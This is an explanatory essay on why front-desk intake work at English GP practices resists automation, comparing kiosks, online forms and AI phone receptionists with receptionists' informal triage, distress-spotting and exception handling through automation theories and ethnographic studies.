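# Why clinic front-desk work resists automation, and what that shows about the limits of AI

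## Clinic front desks and the systems that replace them

A clinic's front desk is staffed by receptionists, who have no clinical qualifications and are the first to deal with a patient, in person or by phone. They answer calls, book appointments and greet arrivals, and in doing so they have considerable influence over who sees a doctor and how soon. Intake is the wider process that runs from a patient's first contact to the decision about who sees them and when. The front desk used to handle nearly all of it, but many clinics now give parts of it to software, such as touch-screen kiosks, patient portals, online forms, symptom checkers, chatbots and, most recently, programs that answer the telephone and hold a conversation.

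Much of the research on this change comes from English general practices, the family-doctor (GP) clinics through which most people enter the National Health Service (NHS). Each practice is an independent business, but nearly all of them work under the same national terms, so a new rule reaches thousands of clinics at once. By 2022 over 95% of practices had an online tool for patients' requests, according to *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, a report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). Since 1 October 2025 every practice has had to keep its tool open throughout working hours, according to NHS England's *Recent changes to the GP Contract* (2025). *AI Triage in Primary Care* reports that patients sent about 2.7 million online requests in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025.

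That gives researchers a large and fairly uniform change to study. But patients in England register with one practice, which holds their record, and pay nothing to see the doctor, so the findings may not apply to front desks that also check insurance and take payment.

### One request, from first contact to appointment

A hypothetical patient, a man of 74, rings his practice at ten past eight on a Monday about a cough. Before a receptionist picks up and makes any decisions, he hears a recorded message, perhaps presses a key to choose a department, and learns his place in the queue. Newer phone systems can also offer to ring him back, a feature that NHS England recommends in *How to improve telephone journeys in general practice*. Some callers give up at this point, and in 2023 only about half of the patients who had tried to phone their practice said it was easy to get through.

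Then a receptionist answers and must first decide whether the call is an emergency. NHS England's *How to improve care navigation in general practice* gives chest pain, weakness on one side of the face or body, and serious difficulty breathing as examples of warning signs. The man mentions none of these, but he stops for breath in the middle of a sentence. The receptionist may or may not notice this or ask about it.

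The receptionist then records the request. NHS England wants practices to ask everyone the same questions, whether they phone, walk in or go online. The questions cover what the problem is, how long it has lasted, whether it is getting worse, what the patient has tried and whether anyone has already seen them about it. They also cover what the patient is worried about, whom they would like to see, and whether they need an interpreter or other help. The receptionist decides how hard to press a caller who would rather not say, and which of the caller's words to put in the note, which is all that anyone reading it later will have.

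The third decision is how long he can wait. NHS England advises practices to agree rules with their clinicians for sorting requests into today, this week and later, and to refer the case to a clinician if the patient disagrees with the answer. This decision matters more under the 2026/27 contract, which requires a practice to deal on the same day with any request it judges clinically urgent. NHS England tells practices to make that judgement without hindsight, on "the information available at the point of first assessment". What the practice could have known therefore depends largely on what the receptionist asked and heard at ten past eight.

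The receptionist then decides whether to send the man to a GP, a nurse, a pharmacist or a service elsewhere, and whether he should be seen in person or dealt with by phone. Getting him help quickly can mean giving up continuity, because the doctor who knows his lungs may be away until Thursday. Before the call ends, somebody also has to tell him what will happen next and what to do if he gets worse, and judge whether he has understood.

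Some cases do not fit the rules. NHS England lists situations in which an experienced clinician should see the patient face to face even if the problem looks trivial, including a third contact about the same complaint, a parent whose worry keeps growing, and a sudden illness whose history makes no sense. The receptionist has to recognise when a caller is in one of these situations. A caller may also have no mobile phone, and so be unable to receive the booking link that the practice normally texts to everyone.

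This call involves three kinds of judgement. The first is informal triage. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, and it is informal when the staff doing it are untrained or have not been officially asked to do it. The second is noticing signs of distress that the patient does not report, such as a pause for breath, tears, or another voice prompting the answers. The third is handling exceptions, which are cases that do not fit the normal procedure and that someone must resolve by judgement.

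The sorting is less informal in England than it once was, now that NHS England publishes advice on how to do it, but it is still somewhat informal. Stockwell, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of the general practice receptionist role and online services*, observed eight English practices in 2021 and 2022 and found that most receptionists learned the work from one another, with no formal training. How well they do it is a separate question from whether the job requires it.

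### What the automated systems do

Products differ mainly in which of these steps they take over and in what reaches them.

| System | What it asks for | What it can perceive | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-in kiosk | Identity, sometimes the reason for the visit | Touches on a screen | Nurse or receptionist |
| Triage kiosk | Answers to branching questions about symptoms | Touches on a screen | Software proposes a priority, which a nurse can check |
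| Patient portal | A choice of appointment, prescription or message | Clicks and text, alongside the patient's record | The patient, within the options the clinic opens |
| Online request form | A description of the problem | Text, sometimes a photograph | Staff who read it later |
| Symptom checker | Answers about symptoms | Clicks and text | The patient, on the software's advice |
| Chatbot | A typed conversation | Text, sometimes a photograph | A clinician if a clinic runs it, otherwise the patient |
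| AI phone receptionist | Spoken answers | Speech | Usually staff who read a written request |

Research on kiosks comes mostly from hospital emergency departments. Lammila-Escalera, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) found only five studies that met their criteria for *Safety and Efficacy of Digital Check-in and Triage Kiosks in Emergency Departments*. In one of them, a Canadian trial, patients entered their main complaint at a check-in kiosk, which sent it to the triage nurses. Two British hospitals used eTriage, which goes further. The patient picks a reason for attending, the answers trigger more questions, and the software suggests one of five priority groups modelled on the nurses' scale.

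A portal such as the NHS App leaves more of the work to the patient. People can use it to order repeat prescriptions, read their records and, at some practices, book appointments. One of the practices that Stockwell and colleagues observed had switched off online booking because patients chose the wrong slots, such as booking a blood test with a GP.

Some online request forms give the patient an empty box, while others ask set questions. HSSIB heard from patients, staff and developers that an empty box lets people describe what matters to them in their own words, but that without prompts they may leave out something a doctor needs. Set questions draw out more detail, but they tend to follow one symptom at a time and can send a patient with several problems down the wrong path. Someone at the practice, often a receptionist, still has to read either kind of form, although some patients whom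 Stockwell and colleagues met believed that writing in bypassed the front desk.

Developers have begun adding AI that sorts the forms before anyone opens them. *AI triage in general practice*, a study listed on the public trial register ISRCTN, compares how quickly English practices complete urgent online requests before and after they turn on such a feature.

Symptom checkers are programs that ask about symptoms and suggest causes or how soon to seek care. The best known in England is the health service's own, NHS 111 online. Some chatbots do similar work. *Healthcare leaders' experiences of implementing artificial intelligence for medical history-taking and triage* describes an automated chat used in four Swedish regions. Patients who seek care online answer its questions, and the software writes a report on their symptoms, likely diagnoses and urgency. Professionals read the report and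 make the decision. A person who describes the same symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot at home gets advice, but no clinic receives a report.

An AI phone receptionist is software that answers a clinic's calls in spoken conversation and passes on a written request. *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), by the local patients' watchdog Healthwatch Doncaster, describes the process. The program picks up at once, however many people are ringing. It asks why the patient is calling, then for details such as name and date of birth. It sends the written answers to the practice, where a member of staff decides what happens next and a GP makes any clinical decision. Patients told the watchdog that nobody had explained the role of staff and GPs to them. A product from the British company Wavenet also passes its results to staff for review, according to Telecompaper's *Wavenet launches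 new AI Receptionist for GP practices*.

This kind of system receives the caller's voice, which a form does not, but it may not make use of a sob or a gasp. Healthwatch Doncaster advises practices to ask the supplier what the software does when a caller is crying. A machine can also have an advantage over a receptionist. NHS England points out that patients are often reluctant to describe a problem aloud in a busy reception area, and that some practices let them type it there instead.

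Most of these systems, then, take a message. A person still does much of the judging, but later and from the written message. For the man with the cough, a message that leaves out his breathing is a greater danger than software that misjudges it.

Some products decide which appointment a patient gets. The trade magazine Management in Practice reported on an evaluation of Smart Triage, which assesses patients' symptoms from their answers to questions and lets them book the appointment it selects. The software allocated 91% of appointments without staff action. When software decides alone, NHS England expects practices to tell patients, get their agreement and offer a review by a person.

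In the biggest English project, NHS England plans to offer an AI triage tool to every user of the NHS App by April 2028. It is unclear whether a clinician will see every request. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) reports that the tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers and writes a summary, which a clinician reviews before the patient hears back. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* describes a wider role, in which the tool either passes information to clinicians or directs the patient to a service, possibly a pharmacy or advice on self-care, so some requests may never reach a clinician.

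### How to score a triage decision

Researchers score triage by comparing it with a reference judgement. Under-triage means rating a case less urgent than the reference does, and over-triage means rating it more urgent. Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that a person or system rates as urgent.

An invented example shows how these measures interact. Suppose 1,000 people contact a clinic and 20 of them have an emergency. A system with 90% sensitivity puts 18 of the emergencies in the fast queue and 2 in the slow one. Suppose it also wrongly puts half of the other 980 people in the fast queue. That queue then holds 508 people, and only about one in 28 has an emergency. If a clinician needs two minutes to look at each request, getting through the fast queue takes about 17 hours.

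No single figure would show this. A system that labelled every contact urgent would have 100% sensitivity but be useless, while one that labelled none urgent would be right about 98% of contacts and miss all 20 emergencies. Studies may also calculate the rate of under-triage differently, since the two missed patients are 10% of the emergencies but 0.2% of all contacts.

A kiosk's measured accuracy also depends on what it is compared with. The eTriage kiosk agreed with the nurse for only 30.7% of patients, rating 59.2% as more urgent and 10.1% as less urgent. But when the researchers checked which patients turned out to be seriously ill, the kiosk had a sensitivity of 88.5%, compared with 53.8% for the nurses. A study that used only the nurses' ratings as its reference would have counted many of the kiosk's better calls as mistakes.

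Later events are also an imperfect reference. A man whose chest pain proves to be indigestion was still right to go to the front of the queue, and a patient who got prompt treatment may have no bad outcome to record. The English contract also uses a different test, which is what a practice could reasonably conclude at the time.

Other studies judge answers against a panel of doctors or a published guideline, usually with vignettes, which are written patient cases. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) compared chatbots and NHS 111 online on ten vignettes, with answers taken from national guidelines. Such tests are cheap and repeatable. But someone has already decided which facts belong in a vignette, and a large part of a receptionist's work is deciding which facts matter.

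### Three meanings of "resists automation"

People who call front-desk work hard to automate may mean that the job survives. So far it mostly has in the practices that Healthwatch Doncaster describes. Neither of the two that discussed the cost of their AI phone receptionist had cut any reception posts, and the manager of one said the system cost as much as a full-time employee. Practices also reported that the desk got busier as the phones became quieter. Stockwell and colleagues found receptionists taking on new work, such as talking patients through the online services. None of this shows that software cannot do the old work, because a job can also last when its duties change or when someone has to be in the building anyway.

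Smart Triage shows that software can allocate appointments, so the stronger claim that a machine cannot do this task at all is false. Any list of things software cannot do can become outdated. Some limits, though, come from the information available rather than from the software. Neither a program nor a receptionist can hear a man pause for breath by reading a typed form.

The remaining meaning is that a machine can do the task but patients end up worse off. Most of the evidence bears on this claim, which is the hardest to settle because it needs a comparison. The fair comparison is with a clinic's actual receptionists on a Monday morning when every line is ringing or, for some callers, with nobody answering at all.

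## Theories of why front-line judgement is hard to automate

Scholars have given at least six reasons why work like a receptionist's is hard to automate. Most were writing about other jobs, such as bank telling, policing or welfare work, and most wrote before today's language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI phone receptionists. Each reason therefore needs checking against current software.

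### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A good driver, for example, cannot teach a pupil to drive by explanation alone. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, turned this into an economic theory of what computers can do. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to put them into code. They predicted that as computing got cheaper, businesses would replace people with computers in routine tasks and want more people for nonroutine ones. American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted this. Routine work declined from the 1970s, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest.

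Reception work includes both routine and nonroutine tasks as they define them. Their examples of routine work include record-keeping and repetitive customer service, while their nonroutine examples include medical diagnosis and persuading people. Booking a blood test is routine, but deciding that a caller sounds too breathless to wait is not. So the theory never implied that the whole job was safe from automation.

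Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, described two ways engineers get round the problem. One is to change the task until it no longer calls for flexibility. Warehouse robots made by Kiva Systems only carry shelves across a level floor, while people do the awkward work of picking out the goods. An online request form changes intake in much the same way. Receptionists used to turn a patient's rambling worry into a note, and now patients do the difficult part themselves by turning the worry into answers that fit the boxes.

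The other way is machine learning. Autor's example is teaching a computer to recognise a chair. A programmer who lists legs, a seat and a back will leave out some chairs, and a looser list will include tables. A learning program instead works from thousands of labelled pictures, so nobody has to define a chair. Some computer scientists expected such programs to match people as data and computing power grew, while others suspected that they would be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions.

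Machines now do well at tasks whose rules nobody can state, which contradicts the theory in its 2003 form. Autor and his co-authors had left room for this by calling the need for explicit instructions a binding constraint only "at present". They noted that the speech software of the time could handle only rudimentary conversation, and they gave reading a scrawled cheque as an example of a nonroutine task. Software has since learned from examples to read handwriting and to talk to patients on the phone. So a receptionist's inability to explain how she spots an urgent case is no longer much reason to think that software can't spot one.

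Part of the theory still holds. A model can learn only from what somebody recorded, and a receptionist who notices that a regular caller doesn't sound like herself may never write it down. The sceptics' point about exceptions also still implies that software will do well on common complaints and noticeably worse on odd ones. Equal accuracy on both would be evidence against it. An overall score would barely show the difference if there were few odd cases.

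### Discretion when there is not enough to go round

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky gave a different explanation, based on shortage. He wrote that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public have wide discretion over what people get. Their caseloads are too big for them to treat everyone as an individual, so they invent ways of processing people in bulk. At best these are fair and sensible, and at worst they amount to favouritism and stereotyping. Either way, Lipsky argued, these habits become the policy that the public experiences.

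A general practice may have forty callers and fifteen appointments. If its receptionists always hold back two slots until ten o'clock, or always fit in small children, that is the practice's real policy on access, whether or not anyone has written it down.

Lipsky's objection to handing such work to machines was partly moral. "We are not prepared as a society," he wrote, to leave decisions about people to them. This is a claim about what the public will accept, which could change even if the technology did not. His claim that shortage leads to rationing is easier to test. He proposed checking whether similar working conditions lead to similar behaviour. If shortage is the explanation, receptionists under the same pressure should ration in similar ways, and the same receptionist should ration less when there are appointments to spare.

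The theory still applies to present AI, because a more capable model doesn't create more appointments. Software that answers every call at once ends the shortage of people on the phones, but somebody still has to ration the same fifteen slots, either in the program's settings or when staff read the queue. The rule may also get stricter. Lipsky noted that staff often make exceptions, but that clients who push for one risk antagonising them. A program that makes no exceptions stops pushy callers from gaining an advantage, but it also stops receptionists from quietly finding a slot for somebody frail.

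Extra money would not remove all of this discretion. Zacka (2018), a political theorist who did eight months of fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States, found that front-line staff have to use their judgement partly because their instructions are vague and conflict with one another. English practices have similar instructions, to deal with urgent requests the same day and to keep patients with a doctor who knows them, and they can't do both for the man with the cough. A language model can pick one, but then the model is using discretion, and the practice has to answer for a choice that none of its staff made.

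*Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* argues that Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* pays too little attention to managers, who affect how much discretion front-line staff have. Managers' influence matters more with software. A manager who tells receptionists never to double-book knows that they will sometimes do it anyway, but switching off double-booking in a program rules it out for every caller.

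### Work that leaves no record

A third group of scholars studied what people do when events don't go to plan. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that people use a written plan to help them work out how to act, but the plan doesn't determine what they do. A procedure written in one place for use in another never quite fits, so somebody has to deal with whatever it doesn't cover. Sociologists call this articulation work. At a front desk, it might mean ringing a patient whose text message bounced, or noticing that two people with the same name are both waiting for results.

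Such work is easily left out of descriptions of the job. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argued that no work is inherently visible or invisible, because we see work only through indicators that someone has chosen. A clinic that counts calls answered and appointments booked will see only those parts of the job. The workers may not be able to describe the rest, because people are not always aware of their own expertise, as *A Web on the Wind* notes in introducing Star and Strauss's paper.

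On this theory, if a clinic buys software to do all of a receptionist's listed duties, the unlisted work will become extra labour for staff or trouble for patients. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes something similar at an agency that researchers observed for two years. Caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into algorithms, then do more work to repair the algorithms' mistakes. This is one agency doing a different job, but the finding is consistent with the busier front desks that practices around Doncaster reported.

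This theory risks explaining too much, since anyone can blame any later problem on invisible work. Testing it requires a measurement that could count against it, such as the total staff time spent on a request, including corrections and repeat calls. If that time fell after the software arrived, and patients didn't have to do more or come to more harm, the unlisted work would have been less important than the theory implies.

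Call recording also weakens this theory somewhat. An AI phone receptionist can transcribe every call, so conversations that once went unrecorded can become training data. But the transcripts won't show what a human receptionist did after a call, such as walking down the corridor to catch the nurse.

### Revising a rule in the middle of a case

Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, applied Lipsky's ideas to software, focusing on cases that nobody foresaw. A person who meets such a case can think about what the rule is for and adjust it before deciding. An algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, often with great confidence, and can change only after someone marks its decision as wrong.

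Their example is Facebook's ban on nudity. In 2008 mothers protested when the company removed pictures of them breastfeeding, and Facebook changed the rule. Its moderators then had to decide whether to allow a picture if the baby wasn't feeding, the child was much older, or an animal was at the breast. They argued about what the rule was meant to do and worked out answers as the pictures arrived. The software that later took over detecting nudity simply sorted such pictures according to its training.

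A front desk gets cases like these too. Suppose a practice's staff may not discuss a patient with anyone else without consent, and a neighbour rings to say that the woman next door hasn't opened her curtains for two days. The receptionist can see that the rule is there to stop her giving out information, and that she can still listen. A program that needs the patient's date of birth before it can continue may not get as far as taking the message.

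Alkhatib and Bernstein argued that more training data would not solve this. Customs and language change, so old examples become misleading. Some combinations of circumstances are also so rare that a hundred times more data might add only one more example. They suggested sending doubtful cases to people and giving everyone a proper appeal, but they recognized that the first remedy would miss the worst errors, which the software makes with high confidence.

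Unlike most of the other theorists, they also stated what would overturn their argument. They assumed that algorithms cannot change without feedback or further training, and will go on misjudging unusual cases with high confidence. They wrote that a system taking over the role would have to reflect, before deciding, on what is new about a case and on the implications of its decision.

Language models have largely disproved the assumption that algorithms can revise a rule only after the fact, through retraining. A model can use the consent rule, the reason for it and the neighbour's story together to work out whether the rule applies before it answers. The assumption still holds for a kiosk with fixed branching questions.

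Whether models reliably notice that a case is unusual is a separate question that needs testing. If software handled cases unlike any in its instructions as well as receptionists do, that would be strong evidence against the theory. A receptionist who has dealt with the neighbour also remembers the decision and tells her colleagues, but a model that takes each call separately has no record of it unless somebody has built a way to store it.

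The argument's claims about people deserve just as much doubt. Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge that officials have often used their discretion to discriminate. And if Lipsky is right, a receptionist with a full queue will fall back on habit just when she ought to be thinking about what the rule is for. The two theories diverge here. Her advantage over the software should be greatest when she has time to think, and it may disappear when she is busy.

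### Attention, wages and blame

The explanations so far concern how well the work gets done. Another is that a person's attention is part of what the patient came for. The sociologist Allison Pugh makes this case in *The Last Human Job* (2024), which draws on interviews with people such as doctors, teachers and therapists. She uses the term connective labour for the work of understanding another person and letting them feel understood. Evans makes a related point in *The Art of Discretion* by comparing a policy to a theatre script, which is not itself a performance. The policy becomes a service only when two people meet.

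On this view, patients lose something even when the machine makes the right decision. Some of the loss might be practical, if a frightened caller says more to somebody who sounds concerned. But Autor, Levy and Murnane pointed out that the cash machine took over much of a bank teller's job without making polite conversation, so a machine need not do everything a person does to replace them. A patient who only wants a repeat prescription may not miss the conversation either. Patients can also find it harder to speak openly to a person, especially in a crowded reception area. If distressed patients told a machine as much as they tell a person and felt no worse for it, there would be little reason to accept the theory for intake.

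The simplest explanation is that clinics would save too little by replacing receptionists. Autor cites an estimate that the cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand, which gives firms a strong incentive to replace relatively expensive workers. That incentive is weaker for low-paid workers, and a receptionist costs a clinic far less than a doctor does. Autor also conjectured that many middle-skill jobs will last because they combine tasks that are hard to separate. The person who answers the phone also signs for parcels and calms the waiting room, so software that only answers the phone may not save a salary.

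Liability also discourages automation. A practice that lets software turn patients away may have to answer for the software's mistakes, and keeping a person in the process is an inexpensive way to reduce that risk.

Neither the argument from price nor the one from legal risk depends on what the software can do, so neither gives much reason to think the job will stay human if prices or the law change. Both explanations would fail if clinics still used people to sort requests when the software was free and someone else carried the legal risk. The triage tool planned for the NHS App may come close to testing the price argument, if practices don't have to pay for it.

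### Failures of judgement, information and authority

These theories predict different kinds of mistake. A failure of judgement happens when the system has the relevant facts but draws the wrong conclusion. For example, a woman might type that her jaw aches when she climbs stairs but not when she rests, which can be a sign of heart trouble, and the software might send her to a dentist.

In a failure of information, the relevant facts never reach the system. The man with the cough doesn't mention his breathing on the form because he has got used to it, so he goes into the queue for next week, even though the software may have read the form perfectly.

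In a failure of authority, the system has the facts but isn't allowed to act on them or bend a rule. For example, a woman tells an AI phone receptionist that her husband has suddenly become confused. The program marks the request as urgent but can only add it to a list that staff open after lunch.

| Explanation | Failure to expect from software | Would a more capable model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Skills nobody can write down | Judgement, mostly in unusual cases | Yes, and it already has |
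| Discretion under shortage | Authority, when the rationing rule allows no exceptions | No |
| Work that leaves no record | Information | Only if somebody supplies the missing facts |
| Revising a rule during a case | Judgement, in cases nobody foresaw | Yes, if it notices that the case is unusual |
| Attention as part of the service | Information, if patients tell a machine less | Partly |
| Wages and liability | Authority, if fear of blame leads a clinic to restrict the software | No |

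Receptionists fail in all of these ways too. A hurried receptionist may not ask about breathing, and one who asks may not have the power to create an appointment.

Researchers can often tell the failures apart by giving the system the missing fact and running the case again. If the answer changes, the system lacked information. If the answer was already right but no action followed, it lacked authority. Cases in which the system could have asked for the fact but didn't are harder to classify. They are failures of information by the definition above, but the cause was poor judgement about what to ask.

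## Observation studies of receptionists at work

Lipsky's theory implies that receptionists will ration appointments more strictly as fewer remain, and the theory of invisible work implies that much of their work is never recorded. Booking logs can't settle either point, so researchers in the UK have sat beside receptionists and taken notes.

Pope, Driessen and colleagues (2025), in *Bugbears in the Waiting Room*, observed eight English practices between November 2022 and February 2024. They spent four to eight weeks at each, watching the desk, the waiting area and the back office, and interviewed 70 staff and 74 patients. The practices ranged from 5,000 to 33,000 registered patients. *Receptionist input to quality and safety in repeat prescribing* (Swinglehurst, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2011) describes a narrower job at four urban practices. The researchers spent 395 hours shadowing 56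 receptionists and administrators, as well as doctors and nurses, to see how a request for more of the same medicine becomes a signed prescription.

This method, called ethnography, suits work that people struggle to describe, but it can't show whether a decision was right. Swinglehurst and colleagues told staff that they had not come to assess anyone's performance, and neither team compared the receptionists' decisions with a clinician's or followed up the patients who went without an appointment. A field note that a receptionist fitted somebody in shows that she used her judgement, but not whether a doctor would have agreed with her. Practices that let researchers watch may also be better run than most, and staff may take more care while being observed.

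### Judging who can wait

In one call that Pope and colleagues noted, the receptionist asked for a date of birth and the reason for the appointment, then how long the problem had lasted and whether the caller had been to a pharmacist. She asked whether it might be a bite, but the caller wasn't sure. The receptionist said a clinician would ring back, offered to text a link so the caller could send a photograph, and added the caller to the call-back list.

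A program could ask all of those questions, and a language model might well have thought of a bite too. Deciding what to offer is harder, because it depends on which appointments are left. The eight practices capped the number of appointments for each day and held others back to release later. On Monday mornings and around public holidays, the day's supply could run out within 10 to 15 minutes. Staff also reserved a few slots for emergencies. Some of these went to patients a GP had already assessed by phone, and others to people staff considered special cases, such as small children, the very old, the dying and people with mental health conditions.

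The first callers of the day usually had a short conversation and often got an appointment. As the slots filled, receptionists asked for more evidence and began to ask whether the problem was an "emergency" where earlier they might have said "urgent". Two people with the same complaint could therefore get different answers at five past eight and at eleven o'clock, as Lipsky's theory predicts. Pope and colleagues did not count refusals by the hour, so the size of the difference is unknown. They saw no systematic pattern by age or ethnicity in who got an appointment, but they did not count those outcomes either, and a small bias would be hard to notice without counts.

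Some of the sorting happened before a receptionist spoke to anyone. Phone menus typically had eight or nine options and took two to four minutes to hear in full, and asking for a GP appointment was never the first. Patients who knew the system set several alarms to ring at exactly eight. A woman in her seventies or older described being seventeenth in the queue and paying for the call while she waited. None of this has much to do with how ill anyone is, and it's hard to see what patients would lose if software picked up every call at once.

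Interviews with receptionists give similar evidence about appointment slots. *You're only a receptionist, what do you want to know for?* (Litchfield, Gale and colleagues, 2023) analysed interviews recorded in 2019 with 19 receptionists at five practices in the West Midlands. One practice released five or six "emergency" appointments at half past two each afternoon and gave them to whoever asked first, without sorting callers by urgency. The receptionist who described this said that they could sometimes have used twenty.

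Where receptionists did probe, they described working partly from rules and partly from what several called common sense. One said that her practice's policy was to send an ambulance for chest pain that sounded like a heart problem, but that she first asked about other symptoms because a caller with chest pain may have a chest infection. Her questions reduce over-triage, since fewer people with a cough get an ambulance, but they also risk under-triage if she mistakes a real heart attack for something less serious. Interviews can't show how often that happens. Litchfield and colleagues add that common sense rests on personal experience, which can carry mistaken assumptions and bias.

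### Pointing to the computer

The best-known image of receptionists is the "dragon behind the desk". The sociologists Arber and Sawyer used the phrase in *The Role of the Receptionist in General Practice* (1985), and newspapers and researchers have used it ever since. According to Pope and colleagues, Arber and Sawyer drew on a 1977 survey of 1,000 adults in London and the South East. A third found it difficult or impossible to get a same-day appointment, and 40% had bad experiences of talking to receptionists. Arber and Sawyer argued that patients resented receptionists for interfering in medical matters, and expected the hostility to grow as practices became more complicated and rationed more.

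Four decades later, Pope and colleagues still found hostility. Receptionists described patients swearing at them, and staff said the abuse drove colleagues out and left new ones to learn a complicated system. But a surprising number of patients called the receptionists friendly, which Pope and colleagues think is partly because of the computer.

One field note describes an elderly man trying to get an appointment. The receptionist explained more than once that she first had to find out when the duty doctor was free. She checked her screen several times, pressing keys and looking frustrated, until the man understood and sat down to wait. A little later she came over and told him apologetically that all the day's appointments had gone. Other receptionists said there was "nothing left on the system" or sighed as they searched, and some patients sighed along with them.

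Pope and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic distancing" for the way receptionists attribute a refusal to the computer. This puts the receptionist on the patient's side and protects her from abuse, and much of the time she has no appointment to give. But people at the practice chose how many slots to release and which to keep back, so an accurate statement about what is on the screen can still hide a decision. Receptionists also sometimes "found" an appointment or squeezed somebody in, so a patient who takes the first refusal as final may never learn that asking again could have helped.

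An AI phone receptionist could squeeze somebody in only if the practice had authorised it to, and if the practice did so openly, callers would soon start asking for the extra slot. Human receptionists seem able to keep some of their flexibility because few people know about it.

When receptionists had no GP appointment to offer, they often offered something else, such as a pharmacist, a physiotherapist or the practice's online request form. One practice manager defended the forms to reluctant clinicians by saying that they gave staff something to offer patients. These alternatives helped during the conversation, but staff and patients described many cases in which the pharmacist sent the patient back to the GP, sometimes on the same day. One caller wanted a particular doctor, whose first free date was nearly four weeks away. After hearing about the online form and thinking it over, the caller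 booked the appointment.

### Where an online request goes

All eight practices offered some kind of online assessment, but if it found that a patient needed an appointment, the software still passed the request to the reception team. They reviewed it or rang the patient, and some requests then went to a clinician for a second look. On the phone, the receptionist asked again about the symptoms and how urgent they were, so a patient who had typed out an embarrassing problem to avoid saying it aloud might have to say it anyway. Patients whom NHS 111 advised to see a GP also had to start again, using the practice's phone menu or online form.

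Some of this is surely waste, but the second conversation may also catch what the form missed. If the man with the cough had typed "cough, two weeks" and a receptionist had rung him back, she might have heard him stop for breath. Pope and colleagues didn't measure how often a call changed the decision, so it's unclear which effect is larger.

If a practice that uses online forms has safety figures showing little harm to patients, its receptionists' phone calls to them may be part of the reason. A clinic that bought the same forms but dropped the calls could get a worse result. The fieldwork ended in February 2024, before NHS England required practices to keep their online tools open all day, so practices may now have less time to ring people back.

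### Upset, frail and confused patients

There is much less evidence on whether receptionists notice distress. One receptionist told Litchfield and colleagues that some callers have no family and keep her talking for ages. She said she thinks "I've got to go!" and then reminds herself that they have nobody else. If such a caller is worried about an illness and she can't help, she gets a doctor to ring. Knowing the caller makes this possible, and Pope and colleagues also saw receptionists greet regular visitors by name. Knowing patients is probably harder in a practice with 33,000 of them, where much of the work has moved to back offices and a large team shares it.

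The most sustained research on emotion at the front desk concerns the receptionists' own emotions. Ward (2009), in *Managing Emotions*, used observation, interviews and drawings to compare airline cabin crew with receptionists at a group of three practices. Ward describes emotional neutrality, a technique in which a receptionist suppresses what she feels and shows nothing. This takes effort, but the patient sees only a blank face, which Ward suggests may explain the stereotype of the receptionist as a dragon. Ward and McMurray (2011), in *The unspoken work of general practitioner receptionists*, drew on three years of fieldwork in UK practices. They argue that receptionists dealing with illness, recovery and death must manage other people's feelings as well as their own. They also describe a second technique, emotion switching, in which receptionists rapidly change their manner to suit the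 different patients in a queue.

These studies make it hard to describe the job as clerical, but they don't show that receptionists are good at spotting who is in trouble. An observer can't tell how much a receptionist with a neutral face has noticed. Neutrality might even make things worse, if a frightened patient reads it as indifference and says less. Ward did not have permission to speak to patients, so the thesis doesn't include their views on that question.

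These studies can't show how reliably receptionists notice distress, because they don't record the callers whose distress was missed. An observer writes a note when a receptionist remarks that a caller doesn't sound right, but not when an equally unwell caller gets a routine appointment without comment. None of the work described here used the better design, in which clinicians would assess every caller independently and then check which of the unwell ones the receptionists had noticed.

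The wider literature does not fill the gap. *Impact of the clinically oriented roles of a general practice receptionist* (Ban, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 UK studies published since 2000. Most of those on receptionists' experience dealt with booking appointments, and the review cites only one on how staff deal with worried patients. Three others described training, two on domestic violence and one on stroke. *Understanding the contextual and causal factors shaping the work of receptionists* (Hoverd, Brown and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for a further review, but that review can only cover existing studies. It is plausible that receptionists catch distress that software would miss, but for now the evidence is mainly anecdotal.

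### Requests that do not fit

The best evidence is on exceptions, and it comes mostly from Swinglehurst and colleagues, who studied repeat prescriptions, which patients can renew without seeing a clinician each time. In the routine case, the patient ticks a box, staff print the prescription from an approved list in the patient's record, and a doctor signs it. Those steps are well suited to a computer, but more than half of the requests the researchers watched were exceptions. The medicine wasn't on the list, or the patient had asked for it under another name, at another dose, or too early or too late.

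At a practice given the pseudonym Dale, a patient handed in a request form stapled to an empty box of tamoxifen, a drug for breast cancer. The receptionist couldn't find the drug on the repeat list or among the patient's past medicines. She looked at the box again and saw that a hospital pharmacy had issued it. She printed the prescription and put it in the pile for the doctor to sign, saying "I know they will."

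She solved the problem with a piece of cardboard that no electronic form of the time would have carried, though a patient today could send a photograph of it. It is less clear that her solution was safe. Some receptionists feared that doctors signed these piles without checking them properly, and so felt responsible for the checking themselves. If doctors in turn assume that receptionists have checked, the piles go unchecked. Swinglehurst and colleagues warn that asking doctors to endorse what receptionists have started could lead to serious errors.

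In a second scene, at a practice called Clover, staff knew something that was missing from the record. A woman rang for more co-codamol, a painkiller that contains the opioid codeine. The clerk recognised her address as a unit for homeless families and saw an on-screen query about whether she was taking too much. The clerk also remembered that the doctor had recently raised the woman's allowance from 100 tablets to 200. As she began a message to the doctor, an administrator nearby called out that the woman had made an urgent request to the out-of-hours service at the weekend. The clerk found nothing about the request in the record. The two concluded that nobody had scanned the letter in yet, and the clerk left herself a reminder to look again later that day.

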